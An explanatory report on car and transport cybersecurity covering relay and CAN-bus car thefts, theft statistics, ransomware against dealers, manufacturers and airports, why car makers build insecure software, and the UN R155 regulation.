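Criminals have come closer to bulk access by misusing records and accounts. In 2017, US prosecutors charged nine members of a Tijuana-based motorcycle gang over the theft of about 150 Jeep Wranglers, worth $4.5 million. The gang had allegedly obtained codes for duplicate keys from a database meant for dealers. In 2019, people used fraudulent accounts to take about 100 cars from the car-sharing service Car2Go in Chicago, and the company said it had not been hacked. The flaws that Curry and Shah found in manufacturers' servers would have given a thief everything described in the 2011 forecast, including the cars' locations, but no police force has reported such a theft.

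### A key that answers from too far away

A keyless car and its key share a secret. When the driver reaches for the door, the car sends a random number by radio, and the key uses the secret to calculate the correct reply. The reply proves that the right key answered, but not that the key is nearby. For that, the designers relied on the signal normally fading within a few metres.

Thieves relay radio signals between a car in the street and its key inside the house, so the car receives a correct response and unlocks. *Beyond the lock*, by NVCRP, a British partnership of police, government and car makers, describes these relay attacks as still common. The cryptography still works as intended, as Galileo's does when someone rebroadcasts genuine satellite signals.

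A car can check how far away its key is by timing the key's reply. A radio signal takes about 13 nanoseconds to reach a key two metres away and return, and 200 nanoseconds if the key is 30 metres away. Relay equipment adds further delay. This check doesn't work with older keys because their calculation time varies by much more than 200 nanoseconds. Newer ultra-wideband radios can measure the delay, provided the manufacturer turns the check on. In 2024, researchers at the Chinese company GoGoByte found that a Tesla with such a radio still accepted a relayed key. Tesla replied that it was working on the radio's reliability before enforcing the check. That concern is reasonable because a car that misjudges the distance can lock out its owner.

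In a second group of thefts, the thief bypasses the key. An immobiliser is an electronic lock that keeps the engine off until the car recognises its key. In many cars, one control unit checks the key and then sends a confirmation message to the engine's control unit over the CAN bus. Messages on the bus carry no proof of who sent them, so a thief who reaches the wiring can send the confirmation without having a key. Ian Tabor, a car security researcher in London, had a Toyota stolen this way in 2022 and published an analysis of the method with the engineer Ken Tindell.

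The early experiments on cars, which relied on physical access, were a better guide to car theft than the later, more impressive ones over the mobile phone network. Critics had dismissed the early experiments as unrealistic because a saboteur with physical access had simpler options, but that objection doesn't apply to a thief, who wants a car that still drives.

Manufacturers can fix this weakness without authenticating every message on the bus. The two control units need a shared key and a counter to authenticate one message, which the car sends only when it starts.

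### How many thefts are electronic

Police figures for stolen cars are reliable because owners need a police report to claim on their insurance. In England and Wales, police recorded 121,825 thefts of vehicles in the year to March 2025, up from 70,216 ten years earlier, according to official figures that CV Show quotes. In its October 2026 bulletin, the Office for National Statistics reported that a broader count, which includes thefts from vehicles, fell by 7% to 312,231 offences in the year to June 2026.

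Vehicle thefts are also falling in North America. In the first half of 2026, they fell 10% in Canada (Passafiume, 2026, *Auto thefts continue downward trend across Canada, new report shows*) and 21% in the United States (National Insurance Crime Bureau, 2026, *U.S. Vehicle Thefts Fall 21% in First Half of 2026*).

The share of thefts that involve electronic devices is much less certain. British police records don't contain it, according to a letter from the National Statistician reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Motor Vehicles* (2024). The usual figures come from a household survey that asks victims how the thief got into the car. One possible answer is that the thief manipulated the signal from the remote locking device. The table also gives the range in which the true share probably lies, assuming the victims were a simple random sample.

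| Year to March | Estimated share | Thefts in the sample | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13% | 46 | 3–23% |
| 2020 | 36% | 50 | 23–49% |
| 2023 | 40% | 51 | 27–53% |
| 2024 | 58% | 52 | 45–71% |

The rise since 2019 is too large to be chance. The rise from 40% to 58% in the last year could be chance, although it produced the most alarming headlines. The 2024 figure comes from Auto Express' *Car owners warned as keyless thefts continue to soar*, which notes that the sample is small and that victims often can't be certain how a thief got in. The survey also leaves out company vehicles. It covers only how thieves enter a car, so it misses cars that they enter by force and then start electronically.

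London's Metropolitan Police estimates that about 60% of vehicle thefts in the city involve electronic devices. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) reports this figure but doesn't explain how the force arrived at it. The National Police Chiefs' Council believes devices are involved in most British vehicle thefts. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "roughly half".

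### Repairs, prices and the law of 2026

Thieves targeted Jaguar Land Rover's cars so often that some insurers were reluctant to cover them. The company introduced new security measures in November 2022 and says the theft rate of its vehicles has since fallen by more than half, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Car Theft Crisis Pits Manufacturers Against High-Tech Gangs* (2025). Other manufacturers have made keys that switch off when nobody moves them, which protects a key left on a hallway table overnight but not one in the pocket of somebody walking around a shop.

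Some thieves seem to have moved to other brands. Adam Gibson, a police officer who searches shipping containers for stolen cars, told the magazine that he was finding fewer luxury models and more Hyundais, Kias and Toyotas. Car owners as a whole may therefore benefit less than one manufacturer's improvement suggests.

A study by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, found that the devices often cost more than £20,000, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Crime gangs export stolen UK cars to Russia, Africa*. At that price, even an imperfect repair can make the thefts unprofitable if it comes early and the thieves have to buy again. Suppose a gang makes £5,000 on each car before paying for a £20,000 device. If the device works on 50 cars before the manufacturer blocks it, it costs £400 a car and leaves a profit of £4,600 on each. If the manufacturer blocks it after three cars,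 the gang loses £5,000 overall.

*Organised Vehicle Theft in the UK*, by Glantz, Williams and Greig, describes an expensive arms race between manufacturers and criminals, with too few police to help. The share of thefts that led to a charge fell from 9.2% to 2.6% in about a decade. A penalty would have to be worth more than £190,000 to deter a gang that makes £5,000 a car and faces a 2.6% chance of punishment, according to the deterrence condition for false claims at traffic lights.

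Britain has tried to raise that chance. Prosecutors previously had to prove that a person with such a device intended to steal a vehicle. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess, import, make or supply one for vehicle theft, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, and owners are expected to show a legitimate use. Police can now act when they find a device in a car boot, before anyone has used it.

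It is too early to measure the Act's effect. The Chartered Society of Forensic Sciences' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives 29 June 2026 as the date the Act took effect. The latest crime figures end the next day, so the 7% fall in vehicle offences must have other causes. The Act also doesn't apply to sellers abroad unless they send a device into the country.

### Hyundai and Kia cars without immobilisers

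The largest recent wave of car thefts in the United States required no network access and almost no equipment. For years, Hyundai and Kia sold many cars there with ordinary metal keys and no immobiliser. Immobilisers were standard on only 26% of their 2015 to 2019 models, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' models, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute, which insurers fund. In 2022, social media videos showed how easily people could steal these cars, and thefts soared.

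The two companies knew about immobilisers, because they fitted them to the cars they sold in Canada, which has required them since 2007. American rules didn't require them, and leaving them out saved the companies money, while owners and insurers paid for the thefts.

The companies began offering free software upgrades in early 2023. The institute later found that theft claims were about half as frequent for cars with the upgrade as for those without it. According to Insurance Journal's *Vehicle Thefts Declined Nearly 25% Last Year* (2026), the two brands accounted for 21% of American vehicle thefts in 2023 and 14% of the 659,880 in 2025.

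The published percentages imply that thefts of Hyundais and Kias fell from about 217,000 to 92,000, or by 57%, while thefts of other makes fell by 30%. If thefts of the two brands had also fallen by only 30%, thieves would have taken nearly 60,000 more of their cars in 2025. That is a large benefit, but only about a sixth of the national fall in thefts. The upgrade has not solved the problem completely, since the Hyundai Elantra was still the most stolen model in the country. In December 2025, the companies agreed with 35 states to put immobilisers in all their future American cars.

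### Extortion from the businesses around transport

A single attack on a transport company's office computers can cost more than a year's car thefts. Attackers usually use ransomware, software that makes a company's files unusable until the company pays. Many also copy the files and threaten to publish them.

In June 2024, criminals used ransomware against CDK Global, whose software handles sales, repairs and loans at about 15,000 North American car dealerships. Many dealers worked on paper for around two weeks. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated their losses at $1.02 billion. CNN reported that CDK appeared to have paid the extortionists $25 million, which by Anderson's estimate is less than the dealers were losing in half a day. The criminals didn't need to know anything about cars, because the dealers' dependence on CDK's software was enough to make extortion possible.

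Jaguar Land Rover had just made its cars harder to steal when an intrusion at the end of August 2025 led it to shut down its own computer systems. Its factories stopped for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber incidents, estimated that the intrusion cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers with no other customer as large. Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of £196 million for the quarter.

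For comparison, almost 130,000 stolen vehicles cost insurers £640 million in the year to March 2024, according to Insurance Journal. Professional Security reports the think tank's broader estimate for vehicle theft as about £1.77 billion a year. These figures count different things, but the cost of one intrusion at one manufacturer was evidently in the same range as the cost of all car theft in the country.

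On 19 September 2025, ransomware disabled check-in and boarding software that Collins Aerospace supplied to several European airports, including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin. Staff wrote boarding passes by hand. The aircraft were unaffected, but Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of its departures the following Monday. There seems to be no published estimate of the total cost. British police arrested a man in his forties within days and released him on bail.

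Ransomware can put a smaller company out of business. KNP, a British haulage group with about 500 lorries, collapsed in 2023 after an attack destroyed its records, and around 700 people lost their jobs. One of its directors said the attackers had probably guessed an employee's password.

These crimes also happen outside transport. The retailer Marks & Spencer suffered a similar attack a few months before Jaguar Land Rover did, although retailers have long dealt with thieves.

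Criminals use online fraud to steal cargo. Brokers in the United States offer loads on websites where haulage companies bid for them. Criminals impersonate a genuine company, or take over its account, and win the job. They then collect the goods themselves or have an unsuspecting driver deliver them to the wrong warehouse. The broker has checked that the haulage company exists and is insured, but not that the caller represents it. In November 2025, the security company Proofpoint described criminals who broke into hauliers' computers to bid in their name, apparently working with organised thieves.

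CargoNet, which collects theft reports for the industry, estimated losses in the United States and Canada at $455 million in 2024 and about $725 million in 2025. The number of incidents hardly changed, at around 3,600 a year, so thieves were choosing more valuable loads. The totals also include break-ins to parked trailers, and they don't give a reliable share for online fraud. A broker can defend against much of the fraud at little expense by calling the haulage company on a number from an independent register before releasing a load.

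### Why thieves ignore the most dramatic demonstrations

Money explains most of what criminals have done. They favour methods that are cheap, work many times and lead quickly to payment. Stolen SUVs have buyers, and many leave Britain within a day. A company that can't ship its products has a reason to pay a ransom. Nobody pays for an attack that stops a robotaxi from detecting a pedestrian, and researchers spent many months working out how to take control of a moving Jeep, which would have earned a thief nothing extra.

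That explanation works less well for flaws in manufacturers' servers, because a thief could use them to sell a service that finds and unlocks cars. One reason these flaws haven't featured in thefts may be that manufacturers can fix them quickly. They took no more than a day to fix the ones that Curry and Shah reported, while a car whose key answers from too far away may stay vulnerable until its owner scraps it. A thief who has paid £20,000 for equipment would get more use from a flaw that takes longer to repair.

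Manufacturers can use this when they set priorities. Ranking attacks by how frightening they are would put remote control of the brakes first. If manufacturers had also considered who would pay and how many times the method would work, they would have put relayed keys and the factory's office network near the top. Work on the brakes is still justified, because a rare attack that kills people matters even if no thief would bother with it.

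### What the record leaves out

Profit helps predict only the behaviour of people who want money. Official records also undercount crimes that victims can hide. A company that pays an extortionist has reasons to keep quiet, including its reputation and its negotiations with insurers. The Office for National Statistics warns that recorded computer crime doesn't reflect true levels because so many incidents go unreported. In the year to June 2026, the national reporting service recorded 62,241 computer misuse offences in England and Wales, while the household survey estimated 817,000 incidents, about 13 times as many. The household survey excludes businesses. A separate survey found that 19% of businesses had suffered at least one cybercrime in a year, but it can't show how many transport companies paid a ransom.

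Other attacks are hard to recognise, since stolen cars are rarely recovered with evidence of how the thief started them. If criminals had used a manufacturer's servers for a few dozen thefts, the police might well have recorded them as ordinary keyless thefts. A few thousand thefts would have been harder to overlook, because the manufacturer's records would contain a burst of unlock commands from the wrong accounts.

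States may want access they can keep for years, so their best operations won't appear in crime figures. Some also cause damage without seeking money. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and crippled the shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers and put its losses at up to $300 million. The software displayed a ransom demand, but paying didn't recover the files. The United States and Britain attributed it to the Russian military, whose target was Ukraine, and the damage to Maersk was incidental.

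## Why fields new to security build these weaknesses

Checkoway and colleagues broke into a car remotely, which allowed them to describe a thief who sells access to other people's cars. Much of their explanation for why the break-in was possible concerns how car makers buy software.

### Three ways into one car

The researchers worked on a moderately priced sedan. They divided its attack surface by how close the attacker had to be.

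| Kind of access | What the attacker needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect physical | Somebody else to plug in or insert something | Workshop equipment, discs, music players, charging cables |
| Short-range wireless | A transmitter within about 5 to 300 metres | Bluetooth, remote keys, tyre-pressure sensors |
| Long-range wireless | A transmitter over a kilometre away, or a phone connection | Digital and satellite radio, the mobile phone link |

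The researchers studied at least one example of each kind in depth, and every time they found a flaw that gave them control of the car's systems. In one demonstration, two cars more than 1,000 miles apart responded to the same command. For safety, the command only made their audio systems chime.

This was one model, and the researchers concentrated on places where a lot of software handles incoming data. They excluded satellite positioning because dedicated hardware processes most of its signals, which makes it a poor way to take over a car. But an attacker can mislead a car with a false position without taking it over, so even this careful threat model omitted a problem that later became common for aircraft and ships.

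They recommended ordinary remedies, such as refusing Bluetooth connections that the driver hadn't started and removing programs that a part didn't need. They pointed out that security engineers already knew these remedies. To explain why car makers hadn't used them, they looked at where the flaws were and found that "virtually all vulnerabilities emerged at the interface boundaries" between code from different organisations.

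The software that let the car exchange data over a phone call seems to have come finished from a supplier. The researchers found the flaws in the code that connected it to the rest of the telematics unit. Whoever wrote that code had apparently not understood the assumptions built into the supplier's software. The Bluetooth system and the workshop equipment had the same problem. The manufacturer also seemed not to know that the media player contained a leftover function for replacing its software.

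### Parts that each pass their own test

Car makers have traditionally bought software the way they buy wing mirrors, by writing a specification and paying a supplier for a finished part. A buyer can check a mirror by measuring it, but software can meet its specification and still do something dangerous with an input the specification never mentions. Checking for this usually means reading the source code, which suppliers are reluctant to share because it is their main commercial advantage. Researchers also found that control units from different model years did the same job with completely different code because the manufacturer had changed supplier, so lessons from one year's code may not apply to the next.

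Such a purchase can go wrong even when everyone does their job. In a simple example, component A receives numbers from outside and sends them to component B, which works safely only with numbers from 1 to 100. A's supplier assumes that somebody has already checked the numbers, while B's supplier assumes that A checks them. The test for A sends it every number from 1 to 100 and confirms that each comes out unchanged. The test for B sends it the same numbers and confirms that it handles each one safely. Both components pass, but when somebody sends the finished product 5,000, A forwards it and B fails.

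The tests established two facts:

- A: if the input is in range, the output is in range.
- B: if the input is in range, the behaviour is safe.

Together these show that the product is safe if the input from outside is in range, but nobody has guaranteed that it will be. Neither supplier broke its contract, and neither could have found the problem by repeating its own test. Only the manufacturer has both parts, and it may not have the source code for either.

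Two components have one pair of assumptions that could clash, and n components have up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Luxury cars had up to 70 control units by 2011, which makes up to 2,415 pairs. If each pair had a one-in-1,000 chance of hiding a clash, the chance of at least one somewhere in the car would be

1 − 0.999²⁴¹⁵ ≈ 0.91.

Most control units interact little with each other, so the number of interacting pairs is lower than the number possible. Still, adding a 71st unit could create up to 70 more.

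The same arithmetic is a reason to be careful with the researchers' main finding. If 14 suppliers each provide five of the 70 units, only 140 of the 2,415 pairs join units from the same supplier, and the other 94% cross a company boundary. Random clashes would then occur almost entirely between companies, even if two companies misunderstood each other no more often than two teams in one company. The finding that the flaws were in the connecting code is stronger, because they could have been inside the finished parts. Checkoway and colleagues acknowledge that all kinds of software have interface problems, and argue only that how the car industry buys parts makes these problems particularly likely.

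Connected cars have since gained interfaces to products that car makers never ordered, such as home chargers and trackers that owners buy online. Medam (2026), in *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs*, traced seven past cases to see how news of a flaw in such a product would reach the car maker. Medam found no provision in the European rules that obliges the product's maker to tell the car maker, and the only defined two-way route is a contract between them. When an owner buys a tracker online, the two companies may have no such contract. A researcher who wants to report a flaw may also not know whom to contact. Medam cites a study of 77 plug-in devices on the American market that found no contact for the makers of 30 of them.

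### Engineers trained for accidents

Checkoway and colleagues' second reason for the flaws was that cars had not yet faced much pressure from attackers. They compared the cars of 2011 with the personal computers of the early 1990s, which already had flaws when the internet made the machines easy to reach.

Ross Anderson's Light Blue Touchpaper blog post *When safety and security become one* describes two kinds of software that connected cars bring together. Phones and laptops run complex programs that attackers can reach, so companies patch them often and abandon them after a few years. Safety-critical machinery has tended to run simple, stable programs that engineers test thoroughly and keep off the internet. A connected car has to last as long as that machinery and be patched as often as a phone, and few engineers had experience of doing both.

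Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017) wrote in *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'*, a study for the European Commission, that until a few years earlier no car company executive had any idea that the firm needed a cryptographer. This is probably an exaggeration, because car makers had sold keys that relied on cryptography since the 1990s, though they could buy those keys as finished parts. By 2017, a typical car maker had a few knowledgeable security engineers and several dozen others it had sent on courses.

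*Securing the modern vehicle*, an older Ponemon Institute survey of 593 professionals who worked on or assessed the security of car components, found that 84% were concerned that the industry's security practices were not keeping pace with the threats. This measures worry, though, and many security staff in fields with more security experience, such as banking, are probably worried too.

Training can also lead engineers to mistake a safety measure for a security measure. In *Understanding Common Automotive Security Issues and Their Implications*, Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2019) say that car software engineers generally know safety well but that few have security training. They warn that an engineer without this training can easily mistake a checksum for adequate protection.

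The habit of treating faults as random also affects testing. Suppose a program mishandles one input in ten million. A test with a million random inputs has about a 10% chance of finding the flaw, but an attacker who reads the code can find it directly. More random tests would raise that chance slowly, whereas a colleague with security experience might ask how the program handles inputs outside the specification.

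Car makers already knew about thieves and dishonest owners, so what they lacked was experience with remote attackers.

### Teams that rarely meet

Hiring security specialists doesn't help much if they never meet the people whose assumptions they should question. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) describes safety and security staff who often work in different places and in very unequal numbers. If a project has two security engineers and 20 safety engineers who each hold one review a week, each security engineer would have to attend ten reviews a week to cover them all. They will miss some, and nobody can know in advance which reviews matter.

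*Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) surveyed 95 safety practitioners about working with security colleagues. They largely agreed that the two groups rarely interact when setting a project's requirements or arguing that a system is safe, and that this harms safety work. The survey collected opinions and didn't compare the products of teams that met with the products of teams that didn't.

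Older disciplines also lose information between teams. *Communication channels in safety analysis* (2018) surveyed 39 experts and interviewed 21 at companies that build safety-critical systems. The top ten problems included confidential safety information, fragmented information, and misunderstandings between software developers and safety analysts. Safety engineering is more than 70 years old, so separation between teams seems to cause trouble even when none of the disciplines is new. A new discipline adds another group whose assumptions can get lost.

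For *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (2024), Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues interviewed practitioners at four car-industry companies and two medical technology companies about how they keep the test results and reviews that show a product is secure. The companies often failed to recognise which documents counted as evidence, partly because staff lacked training and partly because there was no process for collecting them. Their handling of safety evidence was far more mature. Many other companies they approached said the subject was on their agenda but nobody was working on it yet, so the six interviewed were probably ahead of most.

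A survey by Lautenbach and colleagues suggests which problems training can solve. They asked eight security experts from the car industry to rate eight tasks. Seven called it difficult to choose a way of distributing secret keys to control units, while only one said the same about choosing the length of the keys. A newcomer can look up the key lengths that security engineers recommend. Distributing keys means agreeing with several suppliers on who installs which key and what a garage does when a unit breaks. Eight people are too few for precise percentages, but the contrast makes sense because a field can learn from security textbooks much faster than it can reorganise its relations with suppliers.

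### Costs that fall on somebody else

An experienced engineer may recognize a flaw but work for a company that has no financial reason to fix it. Suppose a protective measure costs the manufacturer $10 per car and prevents an expected loss of $30, of which the manufacturer would bear $5 and owners and insurers the rest. The measure would save $20 overall but leave the manufacturer $5 worse off. Security training wouldn't change that calculation, but a law making the manufacturer pay for the whole loss would.

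Leverett and colleagues give an example from the American power industry, which has operated dangerous equipment since the 1880s and takes standards seriously. The grid's regulator required security controls for critical equipment, including any power station that could restart while the rest of the grid was down. Operators couldn't pass the cost on to customers, so some plant managers removed the diesel generators that made a restart possible, and the rules no longer covered their plants. This left the grid less able to recover from attacks and ordinary failures.

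When a flaw lies between two companies' products, each company can also blame the other. Leverett and colleagues describe how the makers of networked infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, told hospitals to block attacks at the edge of their networks. The hospitals replied that the pumps should withstand attacks themselves. This is the same clash as the one between components A and B, except that here both sides knew about it.

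Manufacturers can also reduce their costs by choosing how thoroughly their products are tested. A company that needs a certificate to help sell a product will prefer the laboratory with the easiest test. Companies that pay testers to mount a realistic attack on their systems often learn of a flaw in a product they bought but decline to report it to the supplier. According to Leverett and colleagues, the same testers may find the flaw again a few weeks later at another customer, and dozens of companies can stay exposed because none of them reports it.

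### Cars that outlive their software support

Anderson wrote in *Making Security Sustainable* that British cars are scrapped at an average age of about 14 years. He also wrote that car makers thought their responsibility for updates ended five years after they sold the last car of a model.

If a model is on sale for seven years, its support ends 12 years after the first sale. The first car sold goes without updates for its last two years, and the last car sold for its last nine. With steady sales, the average car spends five and a half of its 14 years unsupported. Many cars leave Britain before they are 14 years old for countries where mechanics keep them running as long as they can, so the real unsupported period is longer.

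Updating old software is hard for anyone, so inexperience with attackers explains little of the problem. Engineers test a change on a rig that contains all of a car's computers, which Leverett and colleagues priced at $50,000 or more, and manufacturers would rather rebuild the rig for the next model than keep it for decades. Some suppliers won't promise long-term updates or give the manufacturer the code to write its own, so nobody can repair those parts. Even Google, which has far more software experience than carmakers, stopped supporting its Nexus phones after three years.

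Every software company makes mistakes, but a short support period leaves a car's flaws unfixed while people are still driving it. It can't explain why the car had those flaws when it left the factory.

### Regulators organised around accidents

Governments built car safety regulation in response to crashes. Under the traditional European system, a manufacturer had a design tested and certified once and then sold millions of copies, in a cycle that took around five years. That works for seat belts, because studying a belt doesn't change how cars crash. It is far too slow for software, because an attacker may find a new method next month.

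Regulators also lacked the staff to notice these weaknesses. Anderson wrote that more than two dozen European agencies had a role in car safety but none had any cybersecurity expertise. Leverett and colleagues wrote that the typical European medical regulator employed no engineers and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) apparently employed two.

Such regulators do not always ignore attackers, however. In 2015 the FDA told hospitals to stop using one model of infusion pump, a year after a researcher showed that outsiders could change its settings over Wi-Fi. No patient is known to have died from such an attack. Patients had died in accidents with pumps, some of which have confusing controls, yet the agency appears never to have recalled a pump for being hard to use. In this case it reacted more strongly to a possible attacker than to real accidents. But it declined to investigate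 how many other devices had similar flaws, although researchers had found at least 300.

Governments have sometimes weakened security on purpose. Leverett and colleagues say many cars' remote locks were left easy to defeat because export controls limited the length of cryptographic keys. The officials behind such controls knew a great deal about attackers, and wanted weak cryptography abroad because they carried out some attacks themselves.

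### Is machine learning another newcomer?

Machine learning engineers brought a similar habit into vehicles, because they usually test a neural network on images that resemble its training examples. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes that attackers can deliberately cause some of the errors these networks make.

In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published interviews with 28 organisations about attacks on machine-learning systems, and compared the answers with established practice in software security. Twenty-five of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to protect those systems, which seems similar to the car industry's position a few years earlier.

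Machine learning researchers had already faced attackers in spam filtering. Spam filters learn from examples, and spammers rewrite their messages to get past them, a contest that researchers were modelling by 2004. This knowledge was slow to reach people working on image recognition, perhaps because nobody profited from fooling software that labels personal photographs.

Inexperience explains a perception system's weakness to misleading images less well than it explains a default password. Companies have known for decades how to change a password, but researchers have worked on misleading images since 2013 and still have no defence that stops them reliably. Experienced security engineers would therefore also build a perception system that an attacker can mislead, though they would probably refuse to treat a low error rate as proof of security.

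Machine learning also worsens the problem of parts bought to a specification. Component B's supplier could write "numbers from 1 to 100" in its contract. A supplier of a neural network would have to write something like "images similar to those in our training set", and neither the supplier nor the buyer can check precisely whether a new image qualifies.

### Inexperience or poor incentives

Most of the evidence so far fits two explanations equally well. Companies may build weak systems because they don't know better, or because they do know better but others bear the consequences when those systems fail. The two explanations predict different behaviour in some situations.

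| Situation | If inexperience is the main cause | If poor incentives are | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company learns of a flaw | It repairs the flaw soon | It waits until delay costs more than the repair | Two car brands repaired their login servers in about two hours, while American railways took 21 years to begin replacing their brake radios |
| A company sells under different rules | Its products are equally secure everywhere | They are more secure where the law requires it | Hyundai and Kia fitted immobilisers in Canada but left them out of many American cars |
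| An experienced software company builds the product | It avoids basic flaws | It has them where customers can't easily leave | Microsoft left Windows needlessly vulnerable for years |
| Researchers publish a serious flaw | The industry learns from the paper | The industry reacts when the public does | The mass recall of Jeeps followed a magazine story in 2015, not the research of 2010 and 2011 |

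The immobilisers are the clearest example, because only the rules differed between the two countries. Microsoft, another good example, was over 25 years old when it made security a priority in 2002. Leverett and colleagues attribute the change to angry customers and the threat of competition from Apple and Linux.

The other two rows are less decisive. Repairing a server is cheap, so a company will do it quickly whichever explanation is right. The railways' delay shows that knowledge wasn't enough, but the fix would have been slow even for a company eager to pay, because thousands of devices from several makers had to keep working together. Fiat Chrysler hadn't necessarily ignored the earlier research when it built the Jeep, because Checkoway and colleagues worked on a different car and reported that the industry had fixed many of the flaws they found or soon would.

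Inexperience and poor incentives overlap as explanations, because companies decide how much experience to acquire. Leverett and colleagues mention power equipment makers with 100,000 employees, including 10,000 engineers, of whom three or four specialised in security. Such a company could afford to hire 30 more. If it stays inexperienced because it faces no consequences for its mistakes, poor incentives caused the inexperience, and a free training course would help only a little.

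Experienced security specialists make mistakes too, as the default password on commercial login software showed, and they can have a narrow idea of who might attack. In 2010, Anderson and a colleague questioned whether every British home should have an electricity meter with a remote off switch. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ then helped to redesign the meters' security. Few organisations know more about attackers than GCHQ, but it knew most about hostile states. According to Leverett and colleagues, its officials concentrated on a hostile state that might cut off the country's electricity. They paid much less attention to customers who steal electricity or suppliers who cheat their customers, even though the energy regulator feared that fraud against customers would grow.

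### What comparisons exist

A proper test of how much experience and incentives matter would require counting flaws the same way in four groups of products, from newcomers and veterans, with and without strong incentives. For example, testers might spend two weeks on each product. Among companies that don't bear the losses from failures, they might find an average of eight flaws in newcomers' products and six in veterans'. Among companies that do, the averages might be four and two. Experience would then reduce the average by two flaws per product, and incentives by four. Nobody seems to have published such a study, for transport or any other field.

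Equal effort matters because the number of flaws found depends on where researchers look. A researcher who expects an industry to be careless will look there first and find flaws that seem to confirm the expectation, even if the industry is no worse than others.

Comparisons between industries are therefore rough. *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026), about companies that assemble factory control systems in Croatia, reviews earlier studies of industrial automation, which also connected old equipment to networks. These studies identify a lack of skills, complex supply chains and general unpreparedness as the main threats, and one finds that security often depends on relations between organisations. The resemblance to cars is close, but both fields are new to security, so comparing them can't show that more experienced fields do better.

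Aviation and medicine offer a better contrast, though in safety rather than security. Anderson (2022), in *Future challenges in security engineering*, says that markets deliver safety far better in aviation than in medicine. Both fields have known for generations that their mistakes kill people. Leverett and colleagues point to visibility, since everyone hears about a plane crash, while avoidable hospital deaths happen one at a time to people who were already ill. Airlines also pay to retrain pilots for unfamiliar cockpits, which gives aircraft makers a reason to keep controls consistent. Hospitals may use pumps from six makers with different controls and don't retrain staff in the same way. If incentives matter this much for accidents, they probably matter for attacks, which are often even less visible.

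The best figures on change over time come from the security company IOActive, whose *Commonalities in Vehicle Vulnerabilities* (Beaumont, 2023) reviewed a decade of vehicle flaws. The share with a critical impact fell from 25% in 2016 to 10% in 2018, and was 12% in 2022, according to OODA Loop's *Car cybersecurity study shows drop in critical vulnerabilities over past decade* (2023). The share rated critical for likelihood of attack fell from 7% in 2016 to 1% in 2022.

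Most of the fall in impact came before the car industry's 2021 cybersecurity standard and the UN regulation that took effect in 2022, so the industry may have learned to improve security without being required to. Financial incentives could explain the fall almost as well, because the Jeep recall had just shown every manufacturer what a security flaw could cost. IOActive's figures are also shares, which can fall simply because testers report more minor flaws, and they depend on which parts its researchers examined.

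The UN regulation could provide a clearer test. It became compulsory for all new cars in the EU in July 2024, while the United States has no equivalent. Several manufacturers sell closely related models in both places. If testers found the American versions less secure, lack of knowledge couldn't be the reason, just as it wasn't for immobilisers. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because a manufacturer may find it cheaper to write the software once.

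## Rules and engineering practices meant to close the gaps

UN Regulation No. 155 gives manufacturers a strong financial reason to work on security, because they can't sell a new car in the EU without cybersecurity approval. Great Britain has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The companion Regulation No. 156 covers software updates.

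### What a manufacturer has to show

A manufacturer first needs a certificate for the company itself. A national approval authority issues one if the company has a cybersecurity management system. This is a set of processes for finding and handling risks from design until the last car is off the road. The certificate lasts up to three years. With the certificate, the manufacturer can apply for type approval of a particular model. Italy's official method, in Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), treats company certification and type approval as separate procedures.

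The table summarises the main duties in the current text, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) in the Official Journal of the European Union.

| Stage | What the manufacturer must do | How the authority checks |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Assess the risks to the car's parts, their interactions and any outside systems, and reduce them | Reads the assessment and design documents |
| Suppliers | Collect and verify security information from suppliers | Reads the records |
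| Testing | Test the protective measures before applying | Tests a sample of them on a real vehicle |
| On the road | Monitor cars for attacks and new flaws, and respond "within a reasonable timeframe" | Reviews the process, and receives a report at least once a year |

Suppose a manufacturer documents 100 protective measures, five of which don't work, and the authority tests 20 at random. The chance that it tests at least one of the faulty five is

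1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) ≈ 0.68.

A sample of the 100 cannot reveal a measure that the manufacturer never thought of. To reduce this problem, the regulation lists threats that every assessment must cover, and the authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer skipped one. But the authority's tests concentrate on the risks that the manufacturer itself rated high, and companies can rate the same risk very differently.

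### Certifying a company or testing a car

Anderson predicted in *Making Security Sustainable* that monthly updates would move safety regulation away from testing before sale. A car updated every month for 14 years runs 168 versions of its software, and a test before sale covers only the first. Certifying the process that produces the software can in principle cover every version.

However, a certificate is weak evidence of any particular car's security. Suppose two companies hold the same certificate and use identical processes that remove 90% of flaws before sale. If engineers at one company write 50 flaws into a car and engineers at the other write 200, the cars go on sale with 5 and 20 flaws. A written rule against default passwords would not have revealed the one left on the two car brands' login servers, but a tester could have found it by trying it.

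Manufacturers can also cheat on product tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected when a test was running and cut emissions only then. Most security flaws, though, are oversights that nobody is trying to hide, so a tester can find them.

An approval from one EU country is valid in all of them, which gives manufacturers a reason to choose the most lenient authority. To counter this, each authority must tell the others how it judges applications before it grants its first approval, and the others can object. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that an authority could approve a car only if it had also certified the manufacturer itself, rather than relying on another authority's assessment, according to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs. A British paper from the previous month had listed the objection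 that this change would have "huge consequences" for manufacturers that use several authorities.

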